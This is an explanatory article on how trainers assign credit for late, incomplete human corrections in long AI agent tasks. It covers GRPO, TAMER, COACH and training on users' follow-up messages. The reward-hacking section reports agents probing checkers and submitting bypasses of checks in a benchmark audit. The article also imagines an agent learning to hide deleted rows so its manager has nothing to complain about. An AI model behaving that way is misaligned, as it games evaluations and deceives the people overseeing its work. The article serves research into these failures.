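# Assigning credit for delayed and partial human corrections in long agent tasks

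## Why a late, incomplete correction is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a number called the reward records how well things went, and a training procedure makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Developers use it to train AI agents, which are language models that work through a task one action at a time by running code, opening files or sending messages. Often a user judges the work some time later, looking only at the finished product and mentioning only the problems they happen to notice.

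To train on a late, incomplete correction, a developer must decide which of the agent's actions it concerns. Researchers call this credit assignment, where "credit" includes blame.

Suppose an agent prepares a sales report in 40 steps, where a step is one action plus whatever the computer or the user returns. At step 6 it picks the wrong exchange-rate file. At step 22 it finds rows with missing fields and deletes them without asking. The other 38 steps are sound. The next day the manager writes "the euro figures are wrong", but never notices the deletion. The message is a correction, which here means any human signal that the agent should have behaved differently, such as a complaint, a low rating, an edit, an instruction, or a person taking over the work.

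### Rewards, returns and advantages

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish (papers also call it a "trajectory" or "episode"). For the sales report, a trainer might give a run a reward of −1 if it leads to a complaint and 0 if it does not, with no reward for individual steps.

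The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Trainers often discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting reduces the noise from distant events that the step probably did not influence. It also builds in the assumption that causes occur shortly before their effects.

Training then changes the model's adjustable numbers, θ, by a policy-gradient update:

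Δθ = α · Σₜ cₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The last term is the direction to move θ to make action aₜ more probable in situation sₜ, and α sets the size of the move. The credit for that step, cₜ, makes the action more likely next time if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Negative credit for the wrong exchange-rate file does not show which file is right, so the lost probability goes to every alternative, good or bad.

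The best choice for cₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent does on average in the same situation. Suppose the manager accepts three reports in four, so the expected return before step 6 is −0.25. Opening the wrong file at step 6 makes a complaint nearly certain and lowers the expected return to, say, −0.95, so the advantage of that step is −0.70. Adding page numbers at step 39 doesn't change the expected return, so its advantage is zero.

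Those figures would be useful to a trainer, but they require an estimate of the expected return at every point in the run. The usual way to get one is to train a second network to predict it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls accurate prediction of this kind notoriously difficult at the scale of a language model, so trainers often use a less demanding method.

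### What simple methods do with one complaint

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, credits every step with the reward of the whole run. If a 40-step run gets a reward of −1, each step gets −1. The update makes the agent less likely to choose the wrong file, but it applies the same penalty to the 38 steps that were fine.

When the fault is early and the reward comes at the end, discounting is worse than equal credit. If the −1 is placed at step 40 and discounted by 0.95 per step, the faulty step 6, which is 34 steps back, gets a weight of 0.95³⁴, or 0.175, while step 39, which did nothing wrong, gets 0.95. The 40 weights add up to about 17.4, so step 6 carries 1% of the total, compared with 2.5% under equal credit, and the last ten steps carry 46%.

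Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes another route. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it comes from DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GRPO does without the second network. The trainer runs the same task several times and scores each run against the others. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula as

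advantage = (reward of this run − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent prepares the report eight times and two of the runs draw the complaint. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each failed run gets (−1 + 0.25) / 0.433, which is −1.73, and each good run gets 0.58. Zhang writes the formula without the division, which would give a failed run −0.75. With either formula, every step in a run gets the same number.

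| Step | What the agent did | Equal credit | Discount of 0.95 | GRPO, two failures in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Picked the wrong exchange-rate file | −1 | −0.175 | −1.73 |
| 22 | Deleted incomplete rows without asking | −1 | −0.397 | −1.73 |
| 39 | Added page numbers | −1 | −0.95 | −1.73 |

Groups help because their advantages sum to zero. If all eight runs open the sales database in the same way, the six upward pushes of 0.58 and the two downward pushes of 1.73 on that step cancel out. Over many groups, the remaining pushes fall on the steps that differ between failed and good runs. The choice of file is one of those steps, so training can eventually find the fault even with crude credit.

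*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail. If one run in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, and this larger penalty applies to its sound steps as well as the faulty one. If all eight runs have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

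The same is true of a group of one, which is usually all a deployed agent has. The manager asked for only one report. To form a group of eight, someone would have to produce seven more from the same starting point and persuade the manager to read them.

### Delay, partiality and noise

The manager's message is both late and incomplete, and these defects need different remedies.

Delay is the gap between the fault and the correction, and it is most usefully counted in steps, because each step after the fault is one more candidate for blame. The 34 steps after step 6 all add candidates, while a night in which the agent sits idle before the manager writes adds none. Many of those steps also handled bad data correctly, since the agent converted every euro sale properly at the rates it had. Suppose the agent had gone on to other work and taken another 200 steps before the message came, and the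 trainer attached the −1 to the moment of arrival. A discount of 0.95 per step would then leave step 6 with about six millionths of the blame.

The correction is partial. "The euro figures are wrong" describes a symptom but doesn't identify the step that caused it or how to fix it, and it doesn't mention the deleted rows. The manager never notices that rows are missing, so deleting them doesn't change the chance of a complaint, and the ideal advantage of step 22 is zero. That value correctly reflects the step's effect on the reward but misses the harm to the task. If a table without gaps looks tidier and draws fewer complaints, the deletion even has a positive advantage, and training will strengthen the habit. In the group of eight, the deletion gets an advantage of 0.58 in any run that picked the right file and then deleted the rows.

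Noise is random error in the signal. The manager might misread a column and complain about a correct report, or be in a hurry and pass a wrong one. If this happens in one report in twenty, regardless of what the agent did, the advantage of step 6 shrinks from −0.70 to −0.63. It stays negative, and more runs make the estimate more precise.

More runs also help with delay, though they take extra work, but they don't help with partial corrections. If a thousand managers check the euro figures and never count the rows, the agent will learn to get the figures right and will keep deleting rows. A trainer who treats the missing feedback on step 22 as random error, and waits for it to average out, will become confident in a wrong conclusion.

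### How long runs are in 2026

Forty steps is ordinary for a coding agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. A typical session had about four such exchanges, or roughly 40 actions, though the user could object after every ten or so. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work between user messages lasted around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

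Runs on large projects are much longer. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large software jobs with time limits of two to ten hours and logged 1,300 runs. The average run used 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and the longest used 877 million. Those totals overstate the number of decisions, because the surrounding software sends the accumulated context back to the model at every call. The model itself wrote about 0.5% of the total, but that is still some 140,000 tokens per run, and a single score at the end would have to cover all of them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions, so their runs have no obvious end at which to give a score.

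*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a well-known measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, and agents typically finish several times faster. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (November 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time. This affects credit assignment indirectly, because people who can hand over a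 day's work will tend to look at it after the agent has done that much.

Some evidence suggests that people supervise agents less closely as tasks get bigger. On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Newer users of Claude Code let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5%. Across users, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These corrections are fairly easy to learn from because they arrive while the agent is still working. The manager's corrections are harder to count because they come after the session closes, and Anthropic could not observe in its later study what happened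 to the work after that point.

### Why agent tasks are harder than single answers

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that, in every part of the field, a single final score becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. But length is only part of the problem. Credit assignment works tolerably well for competition mathematics, even though Zhang counts 20 to 100 reasoning steps in a single answer, a range that overlaps heavily with the 20 to 100 or more exchanges of an agent repairing software.

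Zhang's survey, the fullest account of the difference, covers 69 papers from January 2024 to the end of July 2026. Of these, 56 propose core methods for assigning credit: 21 for single-answer reasoning, 31 for agents or for both, and 4 for groups of agents. Zhang describes it as a structured survey whose selection of papers depended on judgement, so the counts show only roughly where researchers have put their effort.

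Much of the difference is that a mathematical solution is easier to replay. A trainer can cut one off at line 12, have the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often the answer is right, which gives a usable estimate of the expected return at that line. To do the same at step 6 of the sales report, the trainer has to restore the database, the shared folder and every other program to their state at that moment. If a colleague has since replaced the exchange-rate file and the old one isn't restored, the rerun tests a different situation.

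The agent also sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a folder may have held two files with similar names and nothing to show which was current. Zhang distinguishes three cases: the agent had the information it needed and chose badly (a decision error), no available action would have given it that information (an information gap), or it made a sensible attempt to find something out that happened to go wrong. Most current methods treat all three alike.

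Zhang proves that when hidden circumstances influence a run, a log of the text, actions and rewards may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an overnight synchronisation that the log doesn't record determines whether the agent opens file A or file B. Each happens half the time, and every run succeeds. In one world, file A always works, but file B works only on the nights when the agent opens it, so a policy of always opening A would succeed every time and a policy of always opening B only half the time. In another world, the roles of A and B are reversed. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no method that reads only the log can tell them apart. Doing so requires either restoring the earlier state and trying the other file, or making assumptions that the log cannot confirm. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full text, only 10 proposed a mechanism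 to address what the agent cannot see.

Single steps are also harder to check in agent tasks than in mathematics. A reader can verify a line of algebra on the spot, but the exchange-rate file opened without an error, and only somebody who knew the company's accounts could have said that it was the wrong one. This is one reason why process supervision, which scores individual steps, is harder to apply to agents than outcome supervision, which scores only the final result. Some steps also matter more than others, and Zhang uses "bifurcation point" for a step at which the choice has an outsized effect on the outcome. Such steps are rare, and people often recognise them only afterwards, so hindsight methods look for them by going back over a finished run.

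Zhang gives two accounts of how much a run's length weakens the training signal. The later and safer one is that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier", because it depends on how the steps vary together and on the baseline that the trainer subtracts. Earlier, Zhang estimates that in a run of 100 exchanges with a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single answer. Zhang also cites an observed failure from a project called RAGEN, in which agents that trained on one sparse reward per run fell into repeating the same safe actions. The RAGEN researchers named this the "echo trap".

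### Reward hacking and unintended objectives

Blame on the wrong steps mostly wastes runs. A reward that leaves out part of the task can teach the agent something nobody wanted.

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. In an audit of agent runs on SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues found at least one suspicious action, such as probing the program that checks the work, in 13.8% of runs. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checks. The benchmark's defences caught every bypass the audit identified, so none earned reward. If one had gone undetected in training, GRPO would have given a positive advantage to every step of that run, including the bypass.

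An unintended objective is a goal the agent learns because it earned reward in training, even though its trainers intended a different one. Suppose the manager keeps checking only the euro figures. "Make the report accurate" and "make the euro figures accurate" then earn the same reward in every run, so training does not favor the first goal over the second. The difference matters when a mistake is in the yen column. "Give the manager nothing to complain about" also fits these rewards, and an agent that has learned that goal does best by hiding the deleted rows.

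## Reading a correction: what it says and when the fault began

A trainer has to turn the manager's one line about the euro figures into training data. How much the trainer can get out of it depends on what the system stored while the agent was working.

### What to record

Much of the research on reading corrections comes from robotics, where a person can take hold of the machine and move it. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) describe such a correction by the path the robot had planned, when the person took hold, the gripper's position and velocity at that moment, and where the person let go. A trainer needs the planned path to tell what the person was objecting to, because the other details show only what the person did.

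A language-model agent rarely has a planned path, because it picks each action after seeing the result of the last one. When a person interrupts the agent, the trainer can store the action it was about to take, but has to let it continue in a copy of the environment to find out what it would have done after that.

For the sales report, a useful record would include the state of the files at each step, the action the agent took or was about to take, the correction itself, and the time it arrived. It should also include what the manager could see, which was a finished table with no log or row count. Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, trained an agent to follow typed instructions in a card-collecting game and timed each action from the moment its animation started on the user's screen.

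They also needed to know which version of the agent had acted. In later rounds of training, they weighted each old example by the action's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that took it, capped at 1. Feedback on an action that the current model would almost never take therefore has little effect on training.

A correction can contain an evaluative signal about how good or bad the behaviour was and a directive signal about what the agent should have done instead. "The euro figures are wrong" is purely evaluative. "Use the March rates" is directive but also implies a negative evaluation.

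### Copy it, compare it, or infer a goal from it

Suppose the manager sends no message, opens the finished report and multiplies the euro column by a factor that corrects it. Training the agent to imitate this edit assumes the manager did what they would want the agent to do in general, but they only chose the quickest way to fix a bad table. An agent that copies them will learn to rescale columns at the end and keep opening the wrong file. The same problem arises in training robots when a person drags the arm out of a bad position, since such a rescue is seldom a good way to do the whole task.

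A more cautious trainer would treat the edit as a preference, and assume only that the corrected version is better than the one it replaced. The usual model gives every behaviour a value V and sets

P(person prefers the corrected version) = Φ((V(corrected) − V(original)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ allows for human error. Training adjusts V until the preferences in the data become likely. The rescaled column can now count as an improvement without counting as the right way to work. But a preference covers everything that differs between the two versions. If the manager replaced formulas with typed numbers while fixing the column, the trainer has recorded a preference for typed numbers. Whatever the two versions share gets no signal at all, and both of them lack the deleted rows.

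The most ambitious reading treats the correction as evidence about a goal that the person has in mind and the machine cannot observe. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, worked this out for a robot arm that carries a coffee mug to a table while somebody sits nearby. They write the person's reward as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of features of the motion, such as how upright the mug is and how far it is from the table, and θ holds the weight the person puts on each. The force the person applies is u, and the last term penalizes pushing. Someone who pushes anyway presumably thinks the robot has the weights wrong, so the robot moves its estimate of θ towards values that would explain the push. A goal learned this way carries over to new situations, so if a person pushes the arm closer to one table, the robot will also pass closer to the next.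 In user studies with a seven-jointed arm, participants were able to teach the robot during a task and preferred it to one that went back to its old path when they let go.

This reading assumes that the person meant every part of the push. Somebody who pushes the mug lower may tip it slightly by accident, and the robot then learns that tipping is fine. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the feature that best matches the push. This protects against accidents, but when a person objects to two things at once, the robot learns only one of them.

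It also assumes that the list of features includes what the person cares about. If φ has no entry for complete data, no setting of θ can represent a preference for keeping the rows, and a complaint about missing rows will change some unrelated weight arbitrarily. Bobu and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, have the robot estimate how well its current model can explain each correction, and learn less from those it explains badly. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

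### Why silence is weak evidence of approval

Nobody complained about step 22, where the agent deleted the incomplete rows. The more likely the manager was to notice a wrong deletion, the more this silence should reassure a trainer. Suppose that one in ten of the agent's deletions is wrong, and that the manager complains about every wrong deletion they notice and never about a sound one. If they would notice nine in ten wrong deletions, silence lowers the chance that this one was wrong from 10% to about 1%. If they look only at totals and would notice one in fifty, silence lowers it to 9.8%. A record of what was on the screen helps the trainer judge which case applies.

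In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a trainer watches the agent and presses keys for good and bad behavior. The agent learns nothing when the trainer presses neither, which is the safe choice. Knox and Stone point out that the trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent was already good enough.

MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, does learn from silence, by modelling when people step in. It models both what the person would prefer the robot to do and what they expect it to do. An intervention becomes likely once the preferred behaviour is better than the expected behaviour by more than some threshold. Silence then means that the person saw too little to gain from stepping in, so the behaviour may still have small faults. Wang and colleagues note that MILE also assumes people choose corrections with higher reward exponentially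 more often. Its account of silence makes sense for somebody standing beside a robot, but it doesn't fit the manager, who could not weigh the loss of rows they did not know about.

Even people who are watching closely often wait before correcting a robot. In a study by Wang and colleagues, 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes, and many did not touch it until it had nearly finished. The same group had found earlier that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seems more competent. A correction is therefore imperfect evidence of when a fault began, and of whether there was one.

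### Which of the last few actions did the person mean?

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), trains a model to predict the person's signal for each action in each situation. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal, without planning ahead. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, so the human has done the hard part of credit assignment. The method then only has to work out which recent action the person was judging.

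In Tetris, where the agent made less than one move per second, each signal could simply go to the latest move. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. In Mountain Car, a simulation of a car that must rock its way out of a valley, the agent acted every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to judge single actions. For such tasks Knox and Stone assume that each signal is aimed at one step, and they put a probability density f(x) over the person's reaction time x. The credit for a step is the probability that it was the target:

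credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

The function f is zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, since nobody reacts faster than that. The credits for all the steps add up to 1.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a uniform density of 1/3.8, or 0.263, per second for delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds. If somebody watching the sales agent live presses "bad" at 10.0 seconds, only what happened between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds can receive credit. The wrong file was on the screen for 2 of those 3.8 seconds, so it gets 2 × 0.263, or 0.53, of the credit. The last column uses a density from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used to run TAMER on a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds.

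| What the agent did | When | Credit, reaction of 0.2–4 s | Credit, reaction of 0.2–0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the rates folder | 5.0–7.0 s | 0.26 | 0 |
| Picked the wrong file | 7.0–9.0 s | 0.53 | 0 |
| Renamed a column | 9.0–9.5 s | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Saved the table | 9.5–10.0 s | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The wide density identifies the right step only because that step lasted long enough to fill half the window. The narrow density puts the blame on two steps that were not at fault. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reports a similar sensitivity in tests of Deep TAMER, which did well with a uniform density from 0.28 to 4 seconds and far worse with one that put most of its weight on the first second.

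Knox and Stone's version of TAMER uses these credits to fit only the weighted average of the four predictions to −1. Deep TAMER instead moves each step's prediction towards −1 separately, and more strongly where the credit is larger. The prediction for saving the table would therefore move slowly towards the full penalty, unless other signals offset this. With 15 minutes of human feedback, Deep TAMER trained an agent that beat human players at the Atari game Bowling.

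An agent that ignores the delay can lose the benefit of feedback. In the maze experiments of *DQN-TAMER* (2018), an agent that simply added the feedback to its reward learned better than one without feedback when the signals came immediately, but this advantage disappeared when they came late.

### Feedback as a comparison with past behaviour

TAMER treats a signal as a fixed label on an action, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that the same action could draw praise or blame depending on what the learner had done before. They had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two attempts, the dog behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their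 dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved tolerably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

They concluded that feedback is closer to an advantage, since it compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour. The fit is imperfect. The tolerable dogs had taken this route all along, so their advantage should have been about zero, but they got the harshest scores. Still, the feedback changes sign as an advantage would. A manager may write "much better than last month" about a report that still has rows missing, and would be disappointed by the same report a year later. Because the standard changes with the agent's behaviour, praise for an old version of the agent is poor training data for a new one.

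COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the feedback f directly as the credit in the policy-gradient update. It needs no second network because the person supplies the comparison. If the feedback equals the true advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum. But to give such feedback, a person has to know how the agent usually behaves, which people estimate by watching it.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed why the difference matters by training a small robot. Using TAMER, they gave it many quick rewards to teach it to stay put when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, it correctly stayed put, but when they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its predicted reward for staying below that for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying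 makes staying more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only those that did not build on earlier lessons. However, one of the researchers did all the training and knew which strategies COACH was meant to exploit.

Neither interpretation is right for every trainer. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) considers feedback that people mean as a reward, as a judgment of the policy or as an advantage. If they mean it as an ordinary reward, TAMER learns a bad policy because it maximizes immediate feedback and ignores later feedback. The paper presents a variant of COACH that converges in all three cases.

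### Reaching further back with a trace

COACH handles reaction time with a fixed shift. On the robot, each signal applied to the action six steps earlier, or 0.198 seconds. To reach beyond that, it keeps an eligibility trace, a running total of recent policy gradients in which older ones fade:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a | s), and then Δθ = α · f · e

Here θ again stands for the model's adjustable numbers, not a person's weights. Each new action adds its gradient to the trace e, after the existing contents shrink by the factor λ. When a signal arrives, it applies to all the remembered actions at once, and most strongly to the recent ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains that traces help with sparse feedback because people tend to watch for a while before they score what they saw.

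MacGlashan and colleagues gave their trainer two traces. Ordinary signals used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight in about 14 steps, or less than half a second. A special strong reward used λ = 0.9999, with a half-life of nearly four minutes. The trainer used it to reward the whole sequence in which the robot had followed the ball to the cylinder. The trainer therefore decided how far back each signal should go, and could decide sensibly because they had just watched the sequence. A trace alone cannot locate a fault. It fades the same way as a discounted return, so a complaint at step 40 would again put the most blame on the page numbers.

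Suhr and Artzi tried a simpler method with many more people. Users of their game typed instructions and pressed a good or bad button whenever they liked. The researchers moved every signal 0.2 seconds earlier and assigned it to the action in progress at that time. If an action received several signals, they used the sign of the sum. This gave 63.1% of actions a reward. Each remaining action then took the reward of the next action that had one, up to eight actions later, except that negative feedback on stopping was not passed back. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%, while the share of wrong rewards stayed at about 7%.

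Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of the gain came from users learning to give instructions that the agent could follow. When Suhr and Artzi brought back the first agent at the end, it scored 70.4% without new training, and they attributed roughly 20% of the improvement to users. Passing rewards back made little difference. In a separate comparison, the method that did so led 80.3% to 78.1% in the third round, but the simpler method soon caught up. Negative feedback mattered more. An agent trained without it scored 76.8% in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for one trained with it.

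Precise credit added little there because most actions had their own feedback. The manager gives one signal for 40 steps. If the trainer attaches that signal to step 40 and passes it back through eight actions, it reaches step 32.

### When the delay is a day

Knox and Stone left for future work the tasks in which a person cannot judge behaviour within a short window, because the behaviour is hidden or its results come late. Most work by language-model agents is like this. If the manager writes the next day, all 40 steps fall outside a four-second density and get zero credit. If the trainer stretched the density to cover 24 hours and each step took 15 seconds, every step would get the same tiny share. After rescaling, each would have 1/40, which is the same as equal credit.

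A wider density can't help, because a reaction time links a signal only to what the person was looking at. The manager may well have started typing two seconds after seeing the euro column. The trainer could then identify which column the manager objected to, which is useful, but the agent produced that column through a chain of steps the manager never saw.

People also find it hard to assign credit when they learn only the final result. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023), in *Credit Assignment*, had people search a grid for the most valuable of four targets, with up to 31 moves per attempt and 40 attempts. Of the several learning models they compared with people, the one that gave equal credit to every move matched human performance best. Models that estimated the value of intermediate positions did worse than people at first but eventually overtook them. A manager who has to say which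 of an agent's 40 steps went wrong has less information than these participants, who were judging their own moves and could remember them.

### The lead-up to an intervention

When a person steps in during a run, the timing is a clue to how the run looked to them beforehand. The 120 people who supervised the robot arm each watched 64 attempts. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths, some of which aimed at the wrong hole. In their first analysis, Wang and colleagues tried to infer the intended hole from when a person took hold of the arm. For corrections made before the last tenth of the motion, combining the timing with the position and direction of the grip gave better guesses than either alone. Once the person let go, the timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm almost on top of the hole.

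Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, later reused the 876 corrections from the same data that came within the first 90% of the planned motion. They turned each correction into pairs of better and worse behaviour, and trained small neural networks to give the better one a higher value. For behaviour after the intervention, they ranked the corrected path above the planned one, either as a whole or at 30 matched points. For behaviour before it, they tried assuming that the value falls at every moment until the person steps in and, separately, that it rises to a hidden peak and then falls. For the second assumption, they used an algorithm that alternates between locating the peak and refitting the values.

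They tested the values on two tasks. Goal inference meant working out where the shape should go, scored by the KL divergence, which measures how far an estimated probability distribution is from the target and is zero for a perfect match. Forecasting meant predicting how many seconds remained before the person would step in. These are the average errors from the runs in which they chose their settings, with lower numbers better:

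| Source of the preferences | Goal inference (KL divergence) | Forecasting (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole path | 0.703 | 1.119 |
| After: 30 matched points | 0.073 | 1.182 |
| Before: value always falling | 0.159 | 0.938 |
| Before: value rising, then falling | 0.239 | 1.109 |

People's actions after they stepped in best predicted where they wanted the shape, and the lead-up best predicted when they would step in. Comparing each moment only with its neighbour worked better than comparing all pairs of moments, which is evidence against the idea that an intervention implies a ranking of everything before it. A model with separate value functions for the lead-up and the correction did about as well as the best single method on both tasks. It also beat a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald adapted to learn values, but MILE normally trains a policy, so this result is little evidence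 of how well the original works.

Wang and Fitzgerald then tested whether the forecasts depended on the order of events by giving the forecaster the same values in shuffled order. Its errors rose significantly for five of the six models. The exception was the model trained on the 30 matched points, whose training did not include the lead-up. Most results also held for participants whose corrections were not in the training data, but the adapted MILE got worse at goal inference and the matched-points model got worse at forecasting.

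Wang and Fitzgerald trained no policy and had no robot act on these values, so nobody yet knows whether the values would make a robot behave better or need fewer corrections. The networks also had access to the true goal during training. The forecasts covered only runs in which somebody intervened, so they do not show when a lack of intervention means approval.

The hidden peak is the closest estimate here of when the fault began. The data contain no independent record of when each fault began, so there was no way to check whether the peaks were in the right place. The cruder assumption of steady decline scored better on both tasks. Steady decline is plausible for an arm that drifts towards the wrong hole in full view. But in the sales report, it would rank the page numbers at step 39 below the wrong file at step 6.

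## Training on the user's next message

Most people correct a language model by writing to it. A button press records only whether an answer was good or bad, but a written reply often also indicates how the answer should have been different. Because the model can read the reply, a trainer can use the model itself to work out what the reply implies about the earlier answer.

### Rescoring an old answer

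Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on the user's next message without a reward, a rating or a second answer. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), needs the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o).

The model writes its answer with only x in the prompt, and the trainer records the probability of each token. When the reply arrives, the trainer adds it to the prompt as a future message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The model does not write a new answer. The trainer runs the old answer through it again and records the new probability of each token. The advantage of token i is

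Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

A token has a negative advantage if the reply makes it less likely. These per-token advantages replace cₜ in the policy-gradient update. Distillation usually trains one model to match another, called the teacher, but here the teacher is the same model after it has read the reply. Hindsight credit assignment makes a similar before-and-after comparison across whole runs.

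In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they said YES or NO only. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability after the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
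| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the model first broke the instruction. After the comma, even a model that has read the complaint will probably finish the sentence, so the later tokens are penalized less. A single reward of −1 for the whole answer would have penalized the correct YES as much as the comma.

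The comparison can also show what should have replaced the comma. If the probability of stopping after YES rises from 0.35 to 0.96, stopping has an advantage of +1.01, even though the model did not stop. One version of SDPO compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, so it uses this advantage directly. The experiments used a simpler version that scores only the tokens in the answer. When a model trains on its own answers, both versions give the same update on average.

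### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. They used about 3% of the collection, which other researchers had selected for signs of feedback such as dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The user replied to an answer in about 14,000 of these conversations, which yielded around 50,000 examples.

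| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before and after | Qwen3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 hard prompts (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four, gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker or less stable in small models, which is plausible because the method relies entirely on the model to interpret the reply. The other two models, both 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

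The selection of conversations also mattered. When Qwen3-8B trained on the same number of random WildChat conversations, it gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of the 2.6 it gained from the selected ones, and it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. The gains did not come from imitating the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. Training Qwen3-4B to copy those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

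An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), had less encouraging results. It used a stronger model to replace answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and then trained smaller models on the new answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7b scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when the stronger model had seen the complaints (6.86, compared with 6.38 when it had not). On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, Vicuna-7b scored lower when the stronger model had seen them (23.38, compared with 27.97). Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

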